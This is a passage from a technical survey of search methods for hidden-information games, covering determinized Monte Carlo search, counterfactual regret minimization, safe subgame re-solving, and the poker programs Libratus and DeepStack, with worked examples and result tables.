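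- **Leaf correlation** is the chance that the final positions reached by two alternative last moves have the same result. PIMC played worst when this was low. The likely reason is that the program could always find a winning last move in each sample, so its earlier moves seemed not to matter.
- **Bias** is the chance that such a matching pair favours one particular player. Its effect was small, but PIMC did somewhat better in lopsided games.
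- **Disambiguation** is how quickly play reveals the hidden information. When it was very fast, PIMC played almost perfectly, because the game soon became a visible one. When it was slow, PIMC lost little to the equilibrium strategy, but so did the random player, since luck decided most games.

They then measured these properties in real card games. In Skat, a three-player German game, and in Hearts, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and each play revealed a card. From the results in artificial games with similar properties, they predicted that PIMC would lose only about 0.1 points a game to an equilibrium strategy.

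A direct test in Skat gave a consistent result. About 15% of deals were still undecided with three tricks left, and on those PIMC lost 0.42 tournament points a deal compared with a CFR solution. Averaged over all deals, the loss was 0.063 points a deal, or about 11 points in a 180-deal tournament, where the standard deviation of a player's score is 778. The test covered only the last three tricks, and CFR does not guarantee an optimal strategy in a three-player game.

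Poker has the opposite properties, since betting does not directly reveal any cards. Long and colleagues tested PIMC in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. At equilibrium, the first player loses 1/18 of a bet per hand.

| Player | Against an equilibrium strategy | Against the best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMC, playing first | −0.056 | −0.083 | 0.03 |
| PIMC, playing second | +0.056 | −0.166 | 0.22 |
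| Random, playing first | −0.161 | −0.417 | 0.36 |
| Random, playing second | −0.130 | −0.500 | 0.56 |

PIMC did as well against the equilibrium strategy as an equilibrium player could, because it avoided moves that are bad whatever the opponent does, and no other mistakes lose bets against that strategy. But an opponent who knew how PIMC played would win 0.166 bets a hand from it when PIMC went second, even though the second player should make a profit.

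### One tree for all the guesses

*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) addressed strategy fusion by growing a single tree whose nodes are the searching player's information sets, whereas PIMC grows a separate tree for each sampled state. Each simulation samples a hidden state, goes down the tree using only moves that are legal in that state, plays the game out, and adds the result to the nodes on its path.

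In the coin game, the nodes for choosing left and choosing right now each collect results from both sides of the coin and average 0.5. Going on is therefore worth about 0.5, so the program correctly stops and takes 0.6.

An opponent's move may be legal in only a few of the sampled states, for example because it needs a particular card. The usual UCT bonus would treat such a move as neglected and try it nearly every time it appeared. Cowling and colleagues replaced the parent's visit count in the bonus with $N'(a)$, the number of simulations in which move $a$ was available:

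$$\frac{W(a)}{N(a)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log N'(a)}{N(a)}}$$

This basic version still assumes the player sees every move the opponent makes. A second version merges moves the player cannot tell apart, but then has to choose among them at random, which makes the simulated opponent weak. A third builds a separate tree for each player, so each simulated player chooses moves using its own information sets.

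The single tree also searches deeper. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game resembling Stratego, 10,000 simulations in one tree reached an average depth of 8.6 moves, while the same number split among 40 trees reached 4.1. All three versions of the new method beat PIMC in this game, clearly when playing one side and narrowly when playing the other, and did not differ significantly from each other. The new method also beat PIMC in a version of four-in-a-row with hidden stones. In the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu it performed about as well as PIMC, because the single tree had far more branches.

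Cowling and colleagues sampled every hidden state with equal probability, so their program did not use the opponent's moves to judge which states were more likely. The search is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and it can give simulated players knowledge they should not have. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, found this last problem especially harmful in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. His program corrected it by sampling the hidden cards again during the search. Because the program had only 40 milliseconds per move, it used a learned evaluation at the leaves instead of playing games out. It won a 2018 competition.

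### AlphaZero with sampled states

*AlphaZe∗∗* (Blüml, Czech and Kersting, 2023) combines PIMC with AlphaZero. Before each move, the program samples several hidden states, runs an AlphaZero search on each, and averages the resulting move probabilities. GIB averaged values instead, but Blüml and colleagues objected that values from different samples are not on a common scale, so a sample in which the player is doing well can count for more than one in which the player is doing badly.

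The two averages can disagree, as in this invented example with two moves:

| Sampled state | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 60% |

Averaging values selects A, while averaging probabilities selects B. If the values are accurate, A is the better move, because it gains a lot in one state and loses little in the other two. Averaging probabilities ignores how much the choice of move matters in each state, but it reduces the effect of a badly inflated value. In Dark Hex, where players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones, the two methods performed similarly with few samples, and averaging probabilities was clearly better only with 20 samples.

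Neither average removes strategy fusion. In the coin game, every search would give most of its visits to going on, so their average would too. Blüml and colleagues suspected strategy fusion in Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, because their program played better with 3 samples than with 6 or 12. The program also drew new samples before every move, so it could switch plans from one move to the next, which they call strategy hopping.

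AlphaZe∗∗ won 59.6% of its Barrage Stratego games against five programs when it examined 25,000 positions per search. It won over 70% of its games against the four programs with hand-written rules, but lost more than 80% against the fifth, P2SRO, which learns by training new strategies against a mixture of its earlier ones. Its results improved in most tests that gave both players more information at the start, such as the position of the flags, as Long and colleagues' work would suggest.

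### MAPLE

*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) combined AlphaZero's network with a single shared tree. The computation such a search needs depends mainly on how often it runs the network. With $k$ sampled states and $N$ simulations for each, AlphaZe∗∗ needs $k\times N$ runs. Information-set tree search samples a new state for every simulation, and the network's move probabilities depend on that state, so the program must rerun the network at every node on the path. The total is $N\times d$, where $d$ is the average depth, which varies from position to position and which the programmer cannot set.

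MAPLE samples $k$ states once, before the search starts, and uses all of them in every simulation:

1. Choose a path down the shared tree with AlphaZero's selection rule.
2. Play that path's moves in each sampled state, dropping any state in which one of them is illegal.
3. Run the network on each remaining state at the leaf.
4. Average the values and pass the result back up the path. Average each move's probability over the states in which it is legal, and use these as the priors for the next moves.

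This takes at most $k\times N$ network runs. In training, MAPLE used 5 states and 16 simulations, or up to 80 runs per move. Strategy fusion can remain below the leaves, because each run evaluates one fully specified board. But the network learns from games whose players could not see everything, so its values may partly account for that.

MAPLE also generates 50 candidate states and searches only the five that a second network rates as closest to what the player has observed over the last eight turns. This network is trained to place the true state nearer to the observations than a false one. Other programs draw samples from a learned belief network or search over sampled states in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board.

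Li and colleagues compared MAPLE with AlphaZe∗∗ and with a version of MAPLE that picked its states at random. The games were 11-by-11 Dark Hex and 9-by-9 Phantom Go, which is Go with the opponent's stones hidden.

| Program | Phantom Go, Elo | Phantom Go, wins | Dark Hex, Elo | Dark Hex, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZe∗∗ | 1,063 | 59.0% | 1,130 | 67.9% |
| MAPLE, random states | 1,209 | 76.9% | 1,076 | 60.8% |
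| MAPLE | 1,354 | 88.5% | 1,266 | 82.2% |

The full program was 291 Elo points stronger than AlphaZe∗∗ in Phantom Go and 136 points stronger in Dark Hex. In Phantom Go, the shared tree and the better choice of states each contributed about half of the gain. In Dark Hex, the shared tree with random states was 54 points weaker than AlphaZe∗∗, so the improvement there came from choosing better states. Li and colleagues did not test AlphaZe∗∗ with the same choice of states, so it is unclear how much the shared tree helps in Dark Hex.

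### Wins are not exploitability

MAPLE's win rates come from 1,500 games against six opponents, two earlier versions of each of the three programs in the table. None of these opponents had trained to beat the final MAPLE. Blüml and colleagues measured only wins because exploitability is hard to compute in large games. They cite a finding that a more exploitable program can beat a less exploitable one. Rudolph, Lichtle and Mohammadpour (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods For Imperfect-information Games*, have since released software that computes exploitability exactly for some games with hidden information.

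The results for MAPLE and AlphaZe∗∗ therefore show which program is stronger among those tested, but not how much either would lose to an opponent who had studied it. PIMC's results in Kuhn poker show how much these two measures can differ. When that loss is too hard to calculate exactly, researchers could train an adversary against the program, as they did with KataGo.

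## Solving one part of a hidden-information game at a time, 2007–2017

The strongest poker programs computed an approximate equilibrium instead of averaging over guesses at the opponent's cards. A learned evaluator could help with this only once researchers had CFR, a 2007 algorithm that finds an equilibrium from a value for each holding, and a method, developed in 2013, for solving one part of a game without making the whole strategy easier to exploit.

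### Counterfactual regret minimization

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have won by always choosing that action than by following the strategy they used. The paper proves that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each information set, so a program can reduce regret at each information set independently.

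On each iteration $t$, both players have a strategy for the whole game. For an information set $I$ of player $p$, let $u^t(I)$ be what $p$ expects to win from there, and $u^t(I,a)$ the same if $p$ always takes action $a$ at $I$. CFR keeps a running total for every action:

$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^t_{-p}(I)\,\bigl(u^t(I,a)-u^t(I)\bigr)$$

The weight $\pi^t_{-p}(I)$ is the probability that the opponent and chance allow the game to reach $I$ when $p$ plays to get there. If that happens 10% of the time, an action that would have won 2 more chips adds only 0.2 to its total. Regret matching, the rule behind the earlier Rock-Paper-Scissors table, then gives the next strategy:

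$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(I,b),0)}$$

If no total is positive, it plays all the actions equally often.

In the earlier table for the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant, where wins involving Scissors count double, only player 1 updated its mix, and player 2 replied perfectly. In self-play both players use the rule, starting from the uniform mix. Against that mix, Rock wins $(0-1+2)/3=1/3$ of a point on average, Paper loses $1/3$ and Scissors breaks even. The uniform mix earns 0 against itself, so the totals are $(1/3,-1/3,0)$, and both players switch to playing only Rock. On the second iteration, Rock earns 0 against Rock, Paper earns 1 and Scissors loses 2. The totals become $(1/3,2/3,-2)$, and the third mix is one-third Rock and two-thirds Paper.

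As before, the answer is the average of the mixes. In a game with several decisions, CFR has to weight that average:

$$\bar\sigma(I,a)=\frac{\sum_t \pi^t_p(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_t \pi^t_p(I)}$$

Here $\pi^t_p(I)$ is the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching $I$. An iteration in which it is 0.9 counts nine times as much as one in which it is 0.1. In the variant, every weight is 1, so a plain average is enough.

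If both players' average regret is below $\epsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching away from the average strategy. After $T$ iterations, the bound on average regret is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

### Solving a smaller copy of poker

CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) calculated that this would take 523 terabytes of memory for heads-up limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, even after merging hands that are identical once suits are swapped. No-limit hold'em is well over a hundred orders of magnitude larger.

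Programmers therefore solved an abstraction, a smaller game meant to resemble the real one, and used its solution during play. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the possible hands into ten groups on each betting round, based mainly on their chances of winning, and had the program play all hands in a group the same way. This cut limit hold'em from about $9\times10^{17}$ states to $1.65\times10^{12}$. Two billion iterations took under 14 days on four processors, and within the smaller game even a perfect opponent could win an average of only 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand against the resulting strategy. For no-limit poker, programs also allowed only a few bet sizes and rounded any other bet to one of those.

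An opponent in the real game is not restricted to the groups. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a way to compute the best reply to a limit hold'em strategy in about a day on 72 processors. Programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition were exploitable for between 135 and 422 mbb/g. Two of them had almost tied in their matches, yet one was exploitable for 135 and the other for 300. Larger abstractions generally reduced exploitability. With longer training on a given abstraction, exploitability in the real game fell at first and then rose slowly, even as the strategy kept improving in the smaller game. The researchers compared this to overfitting.

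No-limit programs did much worse, losing 3,000 mbb/g or more, as reported earlier. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured these losses with an opponent that knows the program's strategy and can therefore work out its exact range after every action. This opponent picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. Its winnings can't exceed those of a perfect reply, so they give a lower bound on exploitability. Grouping hands accounted for considerably more of the loss than restricting bet sizes did.

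In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em by brute force, using 11 terabytes of storage and over 900 processor-years. The same approach was not feasible for no-limit hold'em.

### Why a subgame cannot be solved alone

A poker program reaches only a tiny part of the game in any one hand, so it could play from a rough overall strategy and solve in full detail the part it reaches, called a subgame. In a game with hidden information, a subgame has to include every combination of private holdings consistent with the public state.

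The obvious method is to assume that the opponent has followed the rough strategy so far, use that strategy to compute the opponent's range, and find the best play against that range. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) calls this unsafe subgame solving.

The Rock-Paper-Scissors variant shows the danger, in an example much like one that Brown and colleagues give in the ReBeL paper. Suppose player 2 has computed player 1's mix and, because CFR is never exact, has arrived at $(0.401, 0.400, 0.199)$. Against this mix, player 1's expected winnings are

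$$\text{Rock: }0.400-0.398=0.002\qquad \text{Paper: }0.398-0.401=-0.003\qquad \text{Scissors: }0.802-0.800=0.002$$

where the labels are player 2's replies. Paper is best for player 2, who therefore plays it every time. An opponent who knows this plays Scissors and wins 2 points in every game. Player 2 has risked 2 points to gain 0.003. A more accurate mix would not help, since every reply does equally well against exactly 40/40/20.

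A solver that considers only the subgame treats player 1's earlier choice as fixed, but player 1 can change it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this non-locality with a coin game. Player 1 sees the result of a fair coin toss and either sells the coin or plays on. Selling is worth 0.5 on heads and −0.5 on tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the result, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, which makes playing on worth as much as selling for either result. If the two selling prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same.

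Suppose that in the rough strategy, player 1 plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When player 1 plays on, player 2 then believes that heads is 60% likely, and unsafe solving has player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can exploit this by always selling with heads and always playing on with tails, which wins an average of 0.75 a game. If player 2 played correctly, the average would be 0.

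### Re-solving with the opponent's values

In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) showed how to solve a subgame without making the whole strategy more exploitable. The program can discard its earlier strategy for the subgame if it keeps two lists: its own range at the start of the subgame, and how much the opponent could win from there with each holding against that earlier strategy (the opponent's value vector).

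To recover a strategy, the program builds a slightly larger game and solves it with CFR:

1. Chance deals the opponent a holding as if the opponent had played to reach this point with every one of them, and deals the program a holding from its own range.
2. The opponent, seeing their holding, either takes the stored value for it and stops, or enters the subgame.
3. If the opponent enters, play continues as usual.

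In the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant, player 2 stores the equilibrium values $(0,0,0)$ for player 1's three choices. Always replying with Paper now fails, because player 1 stops with Rock, enters with Scissors and wins 2. Player 2 needs a mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors, with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$, that leaves player 1 nothing to gain by entering with any choice:

$$2z-y\le 0,\qquad x-2z\le 0,\qquad 2y-2x\le 0$$

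Together these give $2z\le y\le x\le 2z$, so $x=y=2z$ and the mix must be 40/40/20. Player 2 recovers the equilibrium without assuming anything about how often player 1 chooses each option.

If no holding is worth more to the opponent than its stored value, the program's complete strategy is guaranteed to be no more exploitable than before, whatever route the opponent took to the subgame and whatever range they brought to it. In practice, solutions are approximate, and exploitability can increase by at most $(n-1)\epsilon_S+\epsilon_R$, where $n$ is the number of holdings the opponent might have, $\epsilon_S$ bounds the error in each stored value, and $\epsilon_R$ is the exploitability of the new solution within the enlarged game.

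Burch and colleagues tested safe re-solving in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They computed a nearly perfect strategy, discarded its second round, and rebuilt that round from the stored lists. As they ran more iterations, exploitability kept falling toward zero, whereas with an unsafe method it levelled off at about 0.08 chips a hand. In another test, they started from a crude strategy that was exploitable for 0.382 chips a hand. Safe re-solving lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while with the unsafe method it was 0.39. However, the unsafe method won slightly more against the crude strategy itself, because its assumption about the opponent was then correct.

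### CFR with only part of the game in memory

The same paper introduced CFR-D, which uses this kind of decomposition to compute the equilibrium itself. It splits the game into a trunk of early moves and the subgames below it. On each iteration, it solves the subgames one at a time for the current ranges, passes their value vectors up to the trunk, and discards their strategies, so only the trunk and one subgame have to be in memory. During play, the program re-solves whichever subgame it reaches.

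Burch and colleagues calculated that CFR-D could solve limit hold'em in under 16 gigabytes, though not in a practical amount of time. CFR needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations to reach an error of $\epsilon$. Each iteration of CFR-D contains further CFR runs of about the same length, so the work grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. Reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much computation in CFR-D, compared with 100 times as much in CFR.

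Nearly all of this time is spent computing value vectors, which are all that the trunk computation uses from the subgames. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a program for games with and without hidden information, describes a hypothetical oracle that supplies the counterfactual values at some depth, so that every CFR iteration could stop there. A learned evaluator can take the place of this oracle.

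### Libratus

Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em, did not use a learned position evaluator. Brown and Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University and describe it in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. It began with a strategy, which they call the blueprint, computed in advance for a simplified version of the whole game. The blueprint treated every hand separately on the first two betting rounds. On the third it sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and on the fourth it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million.

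When a hand reached the third round, Libratus solved the rest of the game without grouping hands, instead of playing the coarse part of its blueprint. If the opponent then bet an amount missing from this solution, Libratus built and solved a new subgame that included the exact bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. For each hand the opponent could hold, the alternative to entering the new subgame was worth as much as that hand's best bet in the existing solution.

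Libratus took the opponent's values from its blueprint but used them differently from Burch and colleagues. Their method guarantees only that the new strategy is no worse than the old one, so it may return the old one with its mistakes uncorrected. Libratus instead used estimates of what each hand would be worth against good play. This gives up the strict guarantee, but for a closely related method Brown and Sandholm prove that exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest level that changing play in the subgames could achieve, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimates.

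A poor strategy can still give good estimates. In a two-round version of hold'em, solving an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game produced strategies, one of which could be beaten for 112 mbb/g. Yet the abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb/g for the second player's equilibrium winnings, close to the true figure of about 37.

Libratus also put less effort into hands the opponent should not have. A player dealt a seven and a two of different suits should fold at once, so an opponent who still holds them has already made a mistake. Libratus added the amount lost by that mistake to the value such a hand received for staying out of the part being solved, which let the solution concentrate on more plausible hands.

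Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in smaller poker games, re-solving once, at the start of the last betting round.

| Game | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, small | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Two rounds, large | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving was the best method in one game and almost ten times worse than no solving at all in another. Libratus used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because it often works well and needs less advance computation. All its later solving was safe. In a separate test with an unfamiliar bet size, a program that rounded the bet was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g, compared with 119 mbb/g for one that used nested safe solving.

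The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition, by 8 ± 15 mbb/g. With nested solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb/g. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the heads-up game, with $200,000 in prize money for the humans. It won by 147 mbb/g and beat each of them individually. If the hands are treated as independent, luck would be very unlikely to produce a result this good ($p=0.0002$). The match did not measure Libratus's exploitability, which nobody could compute for the full game.

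Libratus did not need a learned evaluator because the game left after the second round was small enough to solve to the end during play. In the first two rounds the game was usually too large for this, so Libratus mostly followed the blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it had prepared. The professionals looked for bet sizes it handled badly. Each night, Libratus picked three of the first-round sizes they had used, favouring those that were common and far from the sizes it had prepared, and computed responses to add to the blueprint.

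## DeepStack: a network that returns a value for every poker hand

Researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague built the poker program DeepStack in 2016. It re-solved the game at every decision, stopping its search at a depth limit, where a neural network estimated a value for each hand a player could hold. Libratus always solved to the end of the game, so it could re-solve only late in a hand. DeepStack finished its matches against professionals in December 2016, a month before Libratus began its own.

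### Playing without a stored strategy

Burch and colleagues' re-solving method rebuilds one part of a strategy that the program has already computed, but DeepStack never has a strategy for the whole game. Each time it must act, it solves the part of the game just ahead, picks an action at random using the probabilities in the solution, and discards the solution. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving.

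Between decisions, DeepStack stores its own range and a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold. At the start of a hand, every pair of cards in the range is equally likely, and the opponent's values come from solving the opening with the same depth-limited search. DeepStack then updates both as the hand proceeds.

| Event | DeepStack's range | Opponent's values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack acts | Apply Bayes' rule, using the probabilities in the solution | Replace with the values computed for the chosen action |
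| The dealer turns up cards | Remove hands that contain those cards | Replace with the values computed for those cards in the last solution |
| The opponent acts | No change | No change |

The Bayes calculation is the same as for the raise in the dice game. It needs a betting probability for every hand, so each solution has to cover all the hands DeepStack could hold, not only its actual hand.

The last row of the table is correct even though an opponent's bet is evidence about the opponent's cards, because the stored values already allow for the best action the opponent could take. Suppose that with a pair of nines the opponent can expect 14 chips from betting half the pot and 10 from checking. The stored value for nines is then 14. If the opponent checks, DeepStack re-solves with 14 as the limit for nines, although the check was worth only 10. The limit is looser than necessary, but the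 strategy is no more exploitable than before, because the opponent could have expected 14 chips by betting.

The same limit works for a bet that DeepStack's last solution left out, such as 37% of the pot. DeepStack re-solves from the exact size of the pot, so it never has to round the bet to a prepared size. Using the limit this way assumes that the opponent could not have earned more from an omitted bet than from the ones in the solution. Martin Schmid, one of DeepStack's creators, points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) that leaving out bets could change the stored values considerably.

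DeepStack reconstructs the opponent's range while solving, so it does not keep that range either. As in the earlier method, the opponent can take the stored value for a hand and stop, or enter the subgame. On each CFR iteration, the probability of entering with each hand serves as the opponent's range. If nines have a stored value of 14 and currently win 20 in the subgame, the opponent enters with them more often on later iterations. If they win only 5, the opponent tends to stay out.

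Finding a sensible range this way can take many iterations. For its first action in each betting round, when the search is largest, DeepStack starts from a range that puts 90% weight on an estimate from its previous solution and 10% on a uniform range. If the opponent has already acted in that round, the estimate affects only how often the solver deals the opponent each hand. Every hand keeps some probability, so the safety guarantee of re-solving still holds. If DeepStack acts first, the solver makes the opponent enter with a hand drawn from the estimate 90% of the time, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is wrong.

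The program also departs from the theory by storing the opponent's average values from the solver's own play. These are slightly lower than the values in the proof, which are what the opponent could win with perfect replies to DeepStack's strategy. In preliminary tests on smaller games, using the lower values generally made the strategies less exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that they partly offset the error from inexact solutions, which give the opponent slightly too much at each step.

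### Searching to the end of a betting round

Re-solving to the end of the game at every decision would be far too slow. On the first two rounds, DeepStack searches only until the dealer turns up the next cards, and a network estimates the values from there. Nobody is facing a bet then, so the network does not need a bet size as input.

| Round | Search ends at | Source of leaf values | CFR iterations | Iterations left out of the average |
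|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | Start of the flop | Auxiliary network, then flop network | 1,000 | 980 |
| Flop | Start of the turn | Turn network | 1,000 | 500 |
| Turn | End of the hand | Rules of the game | 1,000 | 500 |
| River | End of the hand | Rules of the game | 2,000 | 1,000 |

A single iteration on the flop works like this:

1. Starting from the two ranges at the current decision, multiply each hand's probability by the chance that the current strategy takes each action with it. This gives both players' ranges at every leaf.
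2. Run the turn network on each leaf with those ranges. It returns a value for every hand of each player.
3. Pass the values back up the tree. For the player who acts at a decision point, a hand's value is the average over the actions, weighted by the current strategy. For the other player it is a plain sum, because the ranges already include the acting player's probabilities.
4. Update the regrets and the strategies with a variant of regret matching, and update the opponent's probabilities of entering.

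The next iteration reruns the network on every leaf with the new ranges. With 49 possible turn cards and, say, 20 ways for the flop betting to end, 1,000 iterations would need nearly a million evaluations for one decision. DeepStack runs these in large batches on a graphics card. It then averages the strategies and values across iterations to get the final strategy and the values it stores, leaving out the early iterations because their results are usually poor.

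The pre-flop search takes the most computation because 22,100 flops are possible. For the first 980 iterations, DeepStack uses an auxiliary network that estimates the average value over all of them in one step. For the last 20, it runs the flop network on every flop, because it will need the opponent's values for the flop that is dealt. It also saves each pre-flop solution and reuses it when the same betting occurs again.

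The depth limit cuts the search from about $10^{160}$ decision points to at most $10^{17}$. DeepStack also considers only a few actions: fold, call, two or three bet sizes, and all-in (a bet of every remaining chip). This cuts the search further, to about $10^7$ decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

Moravčík and colleagues chose these actions by testing how well small sets reproduced the values in 100 random river situations. With fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in, the error summed over all hands was 25.5 mbb/g. A tree nine times as large, with nine betting options, had an error of 18.1 after the same number of iterations. The choice of bet size mattered more than the number of sizes. When the only bet besides all-in was half the pot, the error was 58.2, and when it was twice the pot, the error was 64.8.

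Continual re-solving provably comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium as the network's error shrinks and the number of iterations increases, if the search includes every legal bet. DeepStack considers only a short list of bets to run faster, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### The network and its zero-sum correction

The flop and turn networks have the same design. One input is the pot as a fraction of the players' stacks, which start every hand at 20,000 chips (200 big blinds) each. The other 2,000 inputs describe the two players' ranges. The program sorts the possible hands into 1,000 clusters based on the face-up cards, then adds up each player's probabilities in each cluster. Hands share a cluster if they have similar chances of becoming strong or weak as more cards appear. The face-up cards affect the result only through this sorting.

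The network has about 3.5 million weights and passes its inputs through seven fully connected layers of 500 units each. It outputs a value for each cluster and each player, as a fraction of the pot, and the program converts these into a value for every hand.

Because poker is a zero-sum game, averaging each player's values using that player's range must give two numbers that add up to zero. Seven layers of ordinary units do not guarantee this, so a fixed calculation after the last layer enforces it. With ranges $r_1$ and $r_2$ and raw predictions $v_1$ and $v_2$, the corrected value of hand $h$ for player $i$ is

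$$\hat v_i(h)=v_i(h)-\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{h'} r_1(h')\,v_1(h')+\sum_{h'} r_2(h')\,v_2(h')\right)$$

Suppose each player has two possible hands.

| | Range | Raw prediction | Average | Corrected prediction | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, −0.10) | 0.10 | (0.27, −0.13) | 0.07 |
| Player 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.10, 0.20) | −0.04 | (−0.13, 0.17) | −0.07 |

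The raw averages add up to 0.06 instead of 0, so the network overstates the players' combined winnings by 6% of the pot. Subtracting half of this, 0.03, from all four entries makes the averages 0.07 and −0.07 and leaves the difference between each player's two hands unchanged. The correction was part of the network during training, so the weights adapted to it.

The older programs also grouped hands, but in DeepStack the groups affect only the estimates at the leaves, and on the flop the solver still chooses a separate strategy for every hand. The turn search does group hands in its river betting, to save time. The grouping still loses information. Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018), in *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, built a similar network and compared it with one that took all 1,326 hand probabilities and the 52 cards as separate inputs. On new turn situations,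 the network without groups had about half the error, 0.0143 against 0.0297. They had only 300,000 solved situations, compared with DeepStack's 10 million, so the gap might be different with more data.

### Training on random poker situations

The researchers generated random poker situations, solved each one, and trained DeepStack's networks to predict the solutions, without using human games or complete games of self-play. They started with the turn, because the game left after the fourth face-up card is small enough to solve to the end.

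Each turn situation had random face-up cards, a random pot and a random range for each player. The pot sizes roughly followed those in games between older programs. The ranges needed more care, because they had to include the strange ones that CFR passes through on its way to a solution. The researchers used a procedure that splits the probability repeatedly:

1. Order the possible hands by strength and divide them into a weaker half and a stronger half.
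2. Give the weaker half a random share of the probability and the stronger half the rest.
3. Repeat within each half until every hand has its own probability.

With four hands, the first split might give 0.3 to the weaker pair and 0.7 to the stronger pair. The next splits might divide the 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.2, and the 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.1. Because the early splits affect large blocks of hands, most of the strong hands are likely in some ranges and rare in others. If each hand received an independent random number, the total probability of a block of hundreds of hands would be similar in nearly all the ranges.

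The researchers solved 10 million of these turn situations with 1,000 CFR iterations each, allowing fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Each situation took about nine minutes on one processor core, for a total of more than 175 years of processor time spread over 6,144 cores. Each solution gave a value for each of the 1,128 hands that either player could hold, so one situation provided up to 2,256 training labels, while AlphaGo's value network got one label per game, the winner.

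For the flop, the researchers solved one million situations with DeepStack's own depth-limited search, using the finished turn network to estimate values where the search stopped. This took the equivalent of half a year on one graphics card, spread across 20 cards. They then trained the auxiliary pre-flop network on 10 million situations, labelling each with the flop network's output averaged over all 22,100 flops. Because they trained backwards from the end of the hand, each network needed only the one after it. However, any error in the turn network entered the flop network's labels, and from there the auxiliary network's labels.

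| Network | Training situations | Loss on training situations | Loss on new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 million | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Flop | 1 million | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| Auxiliary pre-flop | 10 million | 0.000053 | 0.000055 |

The flop network's loss was four times as high on new situations as on its training situations, a sign of overfitting. It was trained on a tenth as many examples as the turn network. The auxiliary network had an easier task, because it predicted averages over thousands of flops and there are only 169 strategically different hands before the flop.

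These numbers are Huber losses, which equal half the squared error when the error is less than 1. A loss of 0.026 therefore corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23 of the pot for a single hand ($\sqrt{2\times0.026}\approx0.23$). Moravčík and colleagues note that the losses may overstate the true error, because a situation can have several correct value vectors and the solver finds only one. Programs from 2020 onward took their training situations from self-play instead of generating them at random.

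### What changed from search in Go

DeepStack follows AlphaGo's general plan of training an evaluation in advance, then spending computing time on the position that has come up. Moravčík and colleagues identify three ways that hidden information changed this plan.

| | Search in Go | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed to start a search | The current board | The public state, the program's own range and the opponent's value for each hand |
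| Evaluations of one leaf | One | One on every CFR iteration, each with new ranges |
| Result of an evaluation | One number | A value for every hand of each player |

A Go program could take over a game in the middle and play as well as if it had played from the start, but DeepStack could not do this from the cards and bets alone, because they do not determine its own range.

During play, DeepStack ran on a single gaming graphics card, whereas the single-machine version of AlphaGo used eight. DeepStack took an average of 3 seconds per action, compared with 15 seconds for its human opponents, some of whom were playing several games at once.

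### The matches

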